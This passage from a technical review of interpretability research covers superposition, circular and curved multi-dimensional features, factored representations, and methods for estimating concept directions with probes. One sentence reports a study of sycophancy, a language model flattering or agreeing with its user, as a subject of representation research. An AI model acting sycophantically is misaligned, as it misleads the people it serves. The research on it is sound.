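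The design lets researchers remove everything that one type of layer has contributed. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36 per cent, and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent. Kerce and Fox conclude that the streams have different functions. The experiment shows that both carry information the model uses, but removing either input from a model trained with two would probably raise the loss, whatever their functions.

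Both streams have the full width, so they are not orthogonal subspaces. The model adds them together before computing queries, keys and MLP inputs, so those components receive only the sum and cannot distinguish signals by stream. Superposition can also occur within a stream or within one head's block. The architecture therefore identifies which component wrote a signal but does not separate the features in it.

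Elhage and colleagues could eliminate superposition from their toy models by penalising the size of the hidden activations, but this increased the loss. They expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many more neurons but use only some of them on each input. As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues had found no direct test of this prediction.

### Evidence from real models

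In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's "core hypotheses". The hypothesis is hard to test mainly because nobody knows a language model's complete set of features, so nobody can compare their number with the model's width.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts were the original evidence for superposition, but they have other explanations. If a network stores two features along orthogonal directions at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features without superposition. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found such neurons in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights had assigned several features to the same neuron, and training didn't separate them. Human judgement of what neurons respond to adds uncertainty, because an earlier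 study found that random directions seem to respond to a coherent concept about as often as neurons do.

A study of Pythia models by Gurnee and colleagues provides somewhat better evidence. In early layers, single neurons that responded to a particular two-word phrase also responded to many unrelated ones. Summing the activations of three neurons separated one phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations the researchers checked. This is how overlapping features should behave, but the researchers did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

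Sparse autoencoders find far more directions than the space has dimensions, and many of these directions have a clear interpretation. But the method assumes that activations are sparse sums of many directions, and it returns such a decomposition even when they are not. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starting points. On several standard evaluations, these autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, so high scores alone are weak evidence that a model uses the directions found.

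GPT-2 small has about 65 times as many token embeddings as dimensions, and later layers can still tell the tokens apart. This is the easiest case for superposition because the embedding at each position contains only one token. It is an open question whether models also represent thousands of abstract features this way when dozens of them are active at once.

Adversarial attacks (small changes to an input that cause a large error) can test for harmful interference. An attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with the same readout, so that their contributions add up instead of cancelling. In the toy autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed.

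*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examines this in small classifiers that pass their inputs through a narrow layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the attacks closely followed the directions expected from interference between features, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer was as wide as the number of classes, the class directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

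The same study explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When 30 classes shared ten dimensions and the inputs were uncorrelated, separate training runs arranged the classes differently, and the cosines between classes correlated at only 0.17 across runs. When the inputs were correlated across all the classes, that correlation rose to 0.88, and attacks designed for one network succeeded far more often on the others. In vision transformers trained on small photographs, attacks also matched the interference pattern better when the layer was narrower. In all these experiments, however, the features were the output classes, which the researchers knew in advance.

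## Features that need more than one dimension

In the toy models of the previous section, each feature has one direction and one number for its strength. Elhage and colleagues popularised this view in 2022 as the linear representation hypothesis, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) quotes as the claim that networks represent features "as directions in activation space". The view suits properties of a text that vary by degree, such as formality. It suits the day of the week less well, because Monday is as close to Sunday as to Tuesday, and a line can't keep all seven days next to both of their neighbours.

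### Seven weekdays in a plane

Suppose a model places the days of the week on a circle in a plane of the residual stream, spaced 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees apart. A neuron that reads along the plane's first axis gets the cosine of the day's angle, and one that reads along the second gets the sine.

| Day | Angle | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
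| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first reader gives the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday, but the sign of the second reading distinguishes the days in each pair. A single reader at a slant would give all seven days different values, but even at the best angle some of those values are only 0.19 apart, while neighbouring days in the plane are 0.87 apart. A little noise would therefore make some days hard to distinguish with a single reader.

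Adding n days rotates the plane by 51.4n degrees. Three days after Friday is 205.7 + 154.3 = 360 degrees, which is Monday again, so the week wraps round without a special rule. The first reading after a rotation by φ is

cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ,

which depends on both of the original readings. A model that kept only the cosine could not do this calculation.

### Irreducible features

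Two numbers can also describe two unrelated features that happen to share a plane. To separate the cases, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input in some set. A feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two groups, a and b, that meet at least one of these conditions:

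- The groups are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Such a feature is separable. The latitude and longitude of places might be an example.
- The inputs fall into two kinds that never coincide, and for one kind b is always zero. Such a feature is a mixture. An example is the breed of a dog, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. By this definition, a normally distributed cloud of points is reducible however many dimensions it has, because its coordinates along the principal axes are independent.

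Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a two-dimensional feature meets each one. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the feature's two coordinates over all rotations. It is zero when some rotation makes the coordinates independent, so a high value means the feature is hard to separate, despite the name. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall within a narrow band around any one line. The band extends on each side to a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line.

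For seven equally frequent days spaced evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, the separability index is 1.95 bits. The mixture index is 2/7, or 29 per cent, because a line can pass through at most two of the days. If the plane instead represented two features that never occur together, each active half the time, a band along one axis would contain at least 50 per cent of the points.

Both tests describe how activations are distributed. As Engels and colleagues acknowledge, they do not establish how later components use them, which requires interventions.

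### Circles in language models

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders. Two dictionary directions could span the weekday plane, but both would usually have to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions around the circle, with high cosine similarity between neighbours. The researchers grouped directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and applied the two tests to each reconstruction.

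Researchers found circles in GPT-2 small for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a score that combined the tests. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components of a group, while the first held the overall strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The researchers found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

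They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is".

| Model | Weekdays correct | Months correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

For the two larger models, the researchers fitted a map from the top five principal components of the activation at the weekday or month token to a circle. They then moved the activation to the circle's point for another day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five components. The comparison with the five components is biased in favour of the circle, because replacing only those components left the rest of the activation in place, and it could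 still encode the original day or month.

A plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral, without weekday labels, worked nearly as well as a plane fitted to weekdays in that layer. After the intervention, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by an average of 2.01 with the autoencoder's plane and 2.58 with the fitted plane. When the researchers applied both planes two layers earlier, the autoencoder's plane still gave a lead of 2.32, but the fitted plane had almost no effect.

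GPT-2 has the circles too, but its results are close to guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of the circles that doesn't involve arithmetic. How often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, so in a 12 × 12 table of these rates, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines around the year, and a sine and cosine of the same frequency have equal eigenvalues. A representation that keeps the strongest directions will normally keep both, which places the months on a circle.

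Karkada and colleagues proved this for word-embedding models, and the predicted shapes matched those in large language models. The geometry persisted even when they removed every sentence that named two months. They attribute this to other words whose use also varies with the season or date. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, such as those among musical chords.

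### Llama adds in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by a different method from the rotation in the weekday example. The model combines the month and the interval in the MLP of layer 18, at the last token. The circle of months is present at the token "August", but at the last token the researchers could not reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

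Layer 18 holds an ordinary sum instead. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to output "February", which corresponds to 14. When they copied it from the question about August into an addition prompt, the model output 14. Swaps in this direction gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of examples, counting cases where the model output 114, and never gave the name of a month.

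The model represents the sum on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 share a point. The layer's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of its total, and each writes into the plane of one period. Removing them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while removing all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 per cent.

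These results are compatible with the earlier interventions, although the two studies used different versions of Llama. Moving an activation around the weekday circle changes the model's starting day. The answer would change accordingly whether the model then rotates the circle or converts the day to a number and adds.

### A ring or seven separate points

If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, the positions between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation towards Monday and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday.

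In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that the shifts represent time. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. The weekday plane contained only 0.2 per cent of the variation between hours. When they moved the activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. Steps of the same length along a direction outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

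Uncertainty between two days also leaves the gaps empty. As prompts ranged from "always on Monday, never on Tuesday" to the reverse, activations moved inwards along Monday's spoke, then outwards along Tuesday's once the prompt favoured Tuesday. Moving the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2 changed the model's output in steps, slightly near each day and rapidly in between. Part of this stepped pattern reflects the scores of the weekday tokens, so it is weaker evidence than the other tests. Weekdays are also a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous ones such as colour.

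### Counting characters along a curve

A quantity that isn't cyclic can also need several dimensions if the model has to distinguish many values. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. It sees only tokens, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

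The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but bends through a six-dimensional subspace, the smallest that captures 95 per cent of the variance in the averages. A linear readout after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. This accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along one direction, because the projection of a bent curve onto a suitable direction can rise steadily along its length.

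Storing character counts from 1 to 150 at equal distances along a single ray would make the vector for 150 characters 150 times as long as the vector for one. Normalisation largely discards length, so it would remove most of the difference between neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would separate them perfectly but use 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length, but some distant counts also have overlapping vectors.

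The model uses this subspace. Deleting it in an early layer greatly raised the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect for other tokens. Replacing only the activation's component in these six dimensions with the average component for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

To detect the end of a line, the model compares the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores on a second curve at the line-break tokens. Certain attention heads make this comparison through W_QK. As a simplified example, let both curves be circles in which each character adds 2 degrees, and let W_QK rotate the count by 10 degrees. For count c and line width w, the attention score is then proportional to

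cos(2(c + 5 − w)°),

which is highest when five characters remain, for any line width. If each quantity had only one dimension, the score would be proportional to the product cw, which rises with both numbers and has no peak at a particular difference.

In the example, the peak is too broad to be precise, because the cosine is 1 with five characters left and still 0.77 with 25 left. Extra dimensions sharpen the comparison. If a second plane turns three times as fast, its cosine is also 1 with five characters left but −0.5 with 25 left, so the average of the two cosines falls from 1 to 0.13.

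Claude's attention heads align each character count with a slightly larger line width, although its curves are not exact circles. Several heads in the same layer do this with different offsets. One gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of the heads' outputs separates the two cases. Although each head's output is almost one-dimensional, the sum traces a curve, and two dimensions capture 92 per cent of its variance.

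The last step, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, needs only a single direction. The model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly orthogonal subspaces, where both curves are only moderately bent. In one prompt, the line has room for eight more characters and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten. Whether a word fits depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, the boundary Gurnee and colleagues derived predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

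### Separate subspaces for independent variables

A model could represent several variables together in one large subspace or give each variable its own. Suppose it tracks two hidden yes-or-no variables. A joint representation of its beliefs needs three numbers, because there are four combinations and their probabilities sum to 1. A factored representation needs only two, the probability that each variable is "yes". If the variables are independent and these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability that both are "yes" is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The other combinations can be calculated the same way, so the factored representation loses no information. If the variables always agree, the factored representation loses the information that they do.

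The number of dimensions saved by a factored representation grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a joint representation needs 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five independent random processes in parallel and encoded each combination of outputs as one of 432 tokens, so the token itself didn't show which five outputs it combined. Three were hidden Markov models with three states. The other two were more general processes whose state also has three dimensions, so the counts of 242 and 10 apply to the whole set.

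After training, 11 dimensions held 95 per cent of the variance of the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The main model's stream had a width of 120, too narrow for the joint representation. But models of width 480 gave similar results, so a lack of dimensions does not explain the factoring.

The researchers found each process's subspace by varying that process while holding the others fixed. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions separately and 12 together, so their subspaces were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The token embeddings already had this structure before any attention layer.

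Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated and factoring loses information. At every noise level they tried, the models still reduced their activations to about ten dimensions early in training. The activations later expanded into more dimensions only when there was more noise. The experiments used small models and artificial data. Real concepts are rarely independent, so it is an open question how far language models factor them.

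### Separate subspaces can share heads

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, presented at ICML in 2026, examines transformers trained on factored processes of this kind and finds that even if each variable has its own subspace, it need not have a separate attention head that updates it. Some heads specialise in one variable, some combine to update one, and some contribute to several.

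Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so correct predictions depend only on the sum of what the heads write into each subspace. If a subspace needs an update of 2, one head can write 2, two heads can write 1 each, or one can write 3 and another −1. A head's attention pattern may therefore make no sense by itself, even if the total is exactly what theory predicts. The study's proposed measure, effective subspace attention, combines the heads' attention weights with their W_OV matrices to recover the total contribution to a subspace.

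*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. The paper studies three forms of sycophancy, and the one with the most compact representation in the residual stream had no dedicated attention head.

### A subspace for the task in the prompt

A model can infer a task from examples in its prompt, such as a list of countries with their capitals. Tang, Jiang and colleagues looked for the dimensions that carry information about the task in Llama-3-8B (*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, 2026). They used 34 relations, with 12 examples per prompt, and also made corrupted prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers among the examples.

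In one experiment, researchers computed the covariance between the activations at layer 30 of 32 and the target outputs, then kept just enough of the strongest singular directions to account for 98 per cent of the squared covariance. This took 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions, depending on the run. They then replaced parts of the activation in a corrupted run with the same parts from a clean run.

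| Part replaced | Accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (corrupted prompt) | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| None (clean prompt) | 66.0% | 100% |

In another experiment, the researchers inserted the subspace's content from a prompt that used a different relation. The model followed the new relation in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for one estimated from an unrelated task. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same general pattern.

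The subspace matters for the output, but it may encode the answers as well as the task. Layer 30 is close to the end of the network, and the method selects directions that vary with the target outputs. Labels for 34 relations could produce at most 34 such directions, so the targets must have contained more than the identity of the relation. An inserted activation that encodes "Paris" would restore the right answer just as well as one that encodes "name the capital". Researchers could test whether the subspace encodes only the task by using a new query whose answer the inserted activation cannot already contain.

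The figure of about 70 dimensions is also specific to this setting. With a different method, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a subspace of 1,180 dimensions for in-context inference in Llama-3.1 70B. Larger subspaces in that study restored more of the model's performance but also included information less consistent between contexts.

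### In what sense these features are linear

The linear representation hypothesis combines two claims, which Engels and colleagues separate. One is that every feature lies along a line, and the other is that an activation is a sum of a few active features. They reject the first and keep the second in the form

x = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where fᵢ is a short vector, such as a point on the weekday circle, and the columns of Vᵢ span that feature's subspace. Different subspaces are nearly orthogonal, as single directions are in ordinary superposition. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats a k-dimensional linear feature as a k-dimensional subspace.

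On this view, the weekday is encoded nonlinearly within a linear plane. Projection onto the plane still isolates the day, and the tools for measuring overlap between subspaces still apply. But adding or averaging points within the plane does not combine their meanings. For example, the average of Monday, (1, 0), and Wednesday, (−0.22, 0.97), is (0.39, 0.49), which points exactly towards Tuesday. The three-channel list index in GPT-2 small also encodes an item by a point's position.

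The weaker claim is trivially true if the subspace can be the whole stream, since every activation lies in that. It is informative when the subspace is much smaller than the stream and its contents can change without disturbing other features. Barez and colleagues regard linear features as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, supported by the success of linear readouts and of steering along single directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations under the weaker claim as sums of points from many nearly orthogonal shapes, some straight rays and others curved.

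*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) finds a subspace in vision-language models that stays the same from prompt to prompt, while the arrangement of image representations inside it changes with the context. The same point in that subspace can therefore mean different things in different prompts.

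## Estimating the direction or subspace of a concept from activations

Many of the calculations so far took a concept's direction as given, but in a real model researchers usually estimate it from labelled examples. For example, to look for a truth direction, they run the model on true and false statements, record the activation at the last token of each, and search for a direction that separates the two groups. The common methods can give quite different directions for the same activations because they use different criteria to choose the direction.

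### Three estimates from the same data

The simplest estimate is the difference of class means, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes w · x + b from an activation x and predicts "true" if the result is positive. Training adjusts w and b to reduce its errors. If the activations in both classes vary around their means with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction is proportional to

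Σ⁻¹δ,

where δ is the difference of means. This is Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, gives roughly the same direction when the variation is close to normal and there are enough examples.

PCA ignores the labels, so its first component may have nothing to do with the concept.

Suppose the class means differ by (1, 1), and the two coordinates have independent noise with variances 1 and 9. Multiplying this difference by Σ⁻¹ leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 9, so the best reading direction is (1, 1/9). The table shows how well each direction separates two classes of equal size, with normal noise and a threshold halfway between the means.

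| Estimate | Direction | Gap between means | Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 3.16 | 62% |
| Linear probe | (1, 1/9) | 1.11 | 1.05 | 70% |
| First principal component | (0.03, 1) | 1.03 | 3.00 | 57% |

The concept moves both coordinates equally, but the probe gives the second little weight because it is noisy. The first principal component lies almost entirely along that noisy coordinate. PCA finds a concept's direction only if the concept causes much of the variation. If the means differed by (10, 10), the first component would be within 5 degrees of (1, 1).

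### Reading directions and writing directions

In this example, the direction that best detects the concept is 39 degrees from the direction along which the concept moves the activation. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies it to neural networks. A filter is the best linear predictor of the concept from the activation, and a pattern is the best linear predictor of the activation from the concept. The filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, so the two point in the same direction if the noise is equal in all directions. For a concept with two values, the difference of means is the pattern and a probe's weights are a filter.

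A filter can put weight on a coordinate that the concept never changes. Suppose the concept moves the activation along (1, 0), and the noise in each coordinate has variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. The best reading direction is (1, −0.9), because subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first, reducing its variance from 1 to 0.19. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows this effect in simulated data, where the pattern recovers the concept's direction and the filter points in a different one.

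Researchers should therefore use the filter to detect a concept and the pattern to change it. In the first example, adding (1, 1) moves the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. Adding (1.10, 0.12), a multiple of the filter, changes the probe's output by the same amount, but a later component that reads the second coordinate receives only an eighth of the usual change. Projecting out (1, 1) to delete the concept removes the whole difference between the means, but projecting out (1, 1/9) leaves a difference of length 0.88, which another probe could detect.

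Fel and colleagues point out that a sparse autoencoder's encoder weights act as filters, which detect features, and its decoder weights act as patterns, which write the features back. The covariance-whitened features in attention heads, described earlier, are also filters.

The choice of direction had a large effect on accuracy when Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. In the training photos, the background always matched the type of bird, so the classifier could use the background alone. The researchers estimated a background direction from separate images and penalised the classifier for relying on it. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 61 to 63 per cent with the Fisher direction and above 94 per cent with the difference of means.

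They also tried directions that maximise r²V^γ, where r is the correlation with the label, V is the variance along the direction, and γ is a number the researcher chooses. Setting γ to 0 gives the least-squares probe, 1 gives the difference of means, and very large values give the first principal component. Accuracy was highest for γ between 1 and 2, then fell at larger values as the direction turned towards variation unrelated to the background. The image network stayed fixed in this experiment, so the results don't show what happens when training can change where the network represents the concept.

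### Why angles depend on the inner product

An angle of 39 degrees assumes the ordinary dot product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023; ICML 2024) shows that training does not single out this dot product at the model's output. A word's score is the dot product of the final activation λ and the word's unembedding vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing γ by Aγ and λ by (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves every score the same. But this changes the angles between unembedding vectors unless A is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection or a uniform rescaling. Since the training loss depends only on the scores, it can't determine those angles.

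Park and colleagues choose an inner product by requiring that concepts which can vary freely, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to the causal inner product

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The requirement still leaves one scale factor free for each of d concepts. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so.

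For example, suppose a vocabulary has only four words, with vectors (0, 0) for "king", (1, 1) for "queen", (0, 2) for the French "roi" and (1, 3) for "reine". Going from male to female adds (1, 1), and going from English to French adds (0, 2). The ordinary angle between these differences is 45 degrees. The inverse covariance of the four vectors has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 1), so the causal inner product of the two differences is zero.

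The same matrix converts the direction used to read a concept from the final activation into a direction for changing it. For gender, Cov(γ)⁻¹(1, 1) = (4, 0), which points along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) to the final activation raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by 1 and does not change the score of "roi" relative to "king". Adding (1, 1) instead would raise both relative scores by 2, so the model would become more likely to switch to French.

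Park and colleagues tested the method on word pairs for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. They averaged the differences for all but one pair of a concept and measured how well the remaining pair aligned with the average. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the pairs aligned much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. Adding the writing direction for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. In a related test, adding it made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "king" and "King".

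Most unrelated concepts were also nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but this is weaker evidence because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of work, reports that such orthogonality occurs "practically everywhere, even at places they should not". The alignment of held-out word pairs and the effect on predictions are harder to explain by high dimensionality. Both of these results concern the model's output, and Park and colleagues did not study intermediate layers.

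Angles measured with the ordinary dot product can still be informative in practice. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly orthogonal under this dot product, even though the loss alone does not require it.

Comparing two probes calls for another inner product. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use

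w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ is now the covariance of all the test activations. This is the correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. Take the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10), and suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated with variances 1 and 0.0001. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, so the directions are almost opposite. But the second coordinate hardly varies, and the outputs have a correlation of +0.98.

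This measure closely tracked how well a probe worked on a dataset other than the one it was trained on. Across three models and 24 datasets on truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, a linear fit between the two had an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, compared with 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary cosine. With difference-of-means directions, R² was lower, at 0.79. Calculating the measure requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new dataset, so it helps explain why a probe transfers but does not remove the need for labels.

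### Does the architecture force concepts into linear subspaces?

The success of such simple methods in a nonlinear network needs an explanation. In a February 2026 paper, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the transformer's architecture makes linear structure necessary:

1. The unembedding and each head's W_OV are linear maps from the residual stream.
2. Suppose a model reads a concept through one of these maps. Then there is a vector w such that w · h depends only on the concept's value, where h is the activation in any context.
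3. Two contexts with the same value, such as "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower", must therefore give the same w · h. Their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w.
4. The information about the concept therefore lies in a subspace that is the same in every context.

The second step assumes most of the conclusion, because Saurez and colleagues define a "communicable" feature as one that can be recovered linearly. The theorem shows that if a concept is linearly readable, one reading direction works in all contexts, but it doesn't show which concepts are linearly readable. MLP neurons and attention scores respond nonlinearly to the residual stream, so a model can also use information that isn't linearly readable. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge this limit for attention scores.

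The argument also shows less about writing a concept to the activations than about reading it from them. Even if the filter w is fixed, the pattern that the concept adds to the activation h can vary. If w is (1, 0), the concept could add (1, 5) in one context and (1, −3) in another, and both would raise w · h by 1.

In one experiment, a two-layer transformer learned to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and the probe succeeded. A model therefore does not need linear structure when its output layer is nonlinear. The experiment does not test whether concepts in the middle of an ordinary language model have to be linear, since the MLPs there also process activations nonlinearly.

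Saurez and colleagues also propose finding a concept's direction without labelled examples, by using the activation for its name. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared each attention head's output for a name such as "France" with its outputs for descriptions that avoid the name. On four datasets, the name was closer to its own descriptions than to others in 86 to 98 per cent of heads. Assigning each description to the nearest name was 83 per cent accurate for five countries and 52 per cent for six emotions. These accuracies are optimistic because they come from the best head on each task, but they are well above chance (20 and 17 per cent).

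### Choosing the number of dimensions

With two classes, there is only one difference of means, so this method always returns a single direction. With K classes, the centred means span at most K − 1 dimensions. The means for the seven weekdays could span six dimensions, but the circle described earlier uses only two. Saurez and colleagues derive K − 1 as an upper limit for any concept with K linearly separable values, but this limit does not determine when a concept needs fewer dimensions.

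Researchers can find a smaller subspace by applying the SVD to the centred class means and keeping the directions with the largest singular values, as in the study of character counts. Any cutoff is arbitrary, so it helps to check how held-out accuracy changes with the number of directions. If accuracy levels off after three directions, the rest may add only noise.

Another method trains a probe, projects out its direction, and repeats this on what remains until accuracy falls to chance. The number of rounds measures how many separate directions allow some detection, which can exceed the dimension of the concept's effect. In the two-dimensional example, the first round removes the direction (1, 1/9), leaving a difference of 0.88 between the class means, which is enough for a second probe to succeed. The method therefore returns two directions, although the class means differ along only one.

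Bürger and colleagues proposed a two-dimensional subspace for truth. One direction separates true statements from false ones, whether they are affirmative or negated. The other also separates them, but its sign reverses when the statements are negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the share of truth-related variance each direction explains depends on the layer. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that reverses with negation explained about 38 per cent and the general direction about 10 per cent. In layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent. In later layers, the general direction dominated.

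Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage of the computation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a similar pattern across models, where the truth direction for affirmative statements is closer to the general truth direction in more capable models. The number of dimensions found for "truth" therefore applies to a particular model and layer.

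### Truth or the dataset?

A probe can score well without having found the intended concept, for example by overfitting. If n activations are linearly independent, which is possible when n is no larger than their dimension d, a linear probe can separate them under any labelling. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on 1,116 simple statements about cities, using activations from a stream of width 4,096, so perfect accuracy on the training statements would not show that a probe had found the concept. They tested their probes on separate statements. Another check is to shuffle the labels before training, after which accuracy on held-out examples should fall to chance.

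Shuffling the labels also shows how much of a difference of means is sampling error. Suppose the true difference has length 3 in a 768-dimensional stream with noise variance 1 in every coordinate. With 50 examples per class, sampling error adds about 768 × (1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 31 to the squared length, so the estimate has length 6.3 and a cosine of about 0.48 with the true difference. Shuffled labels would give a length of about 5.5, close enough to 6.3 to show that most of the estimate is noise. With 1,000 examples per class, the cosine would rise to 0.92.

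Shuffling cannot reveal a misleading pattern in the dataset, because it destroys that pattern along with the concept. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares probes with a floor, the accuracy of a classifier given only the words and letter sequences of the text. For statements that one number is larger than another, the floor is 99 per cent, so high accuracy on that dataset is not evidence of a truth direction. The floor is probably this high because such a statement is usually true if it begins with a large number. When Garg applied the same classifier to statements with "smaller", its accuracy was zero.

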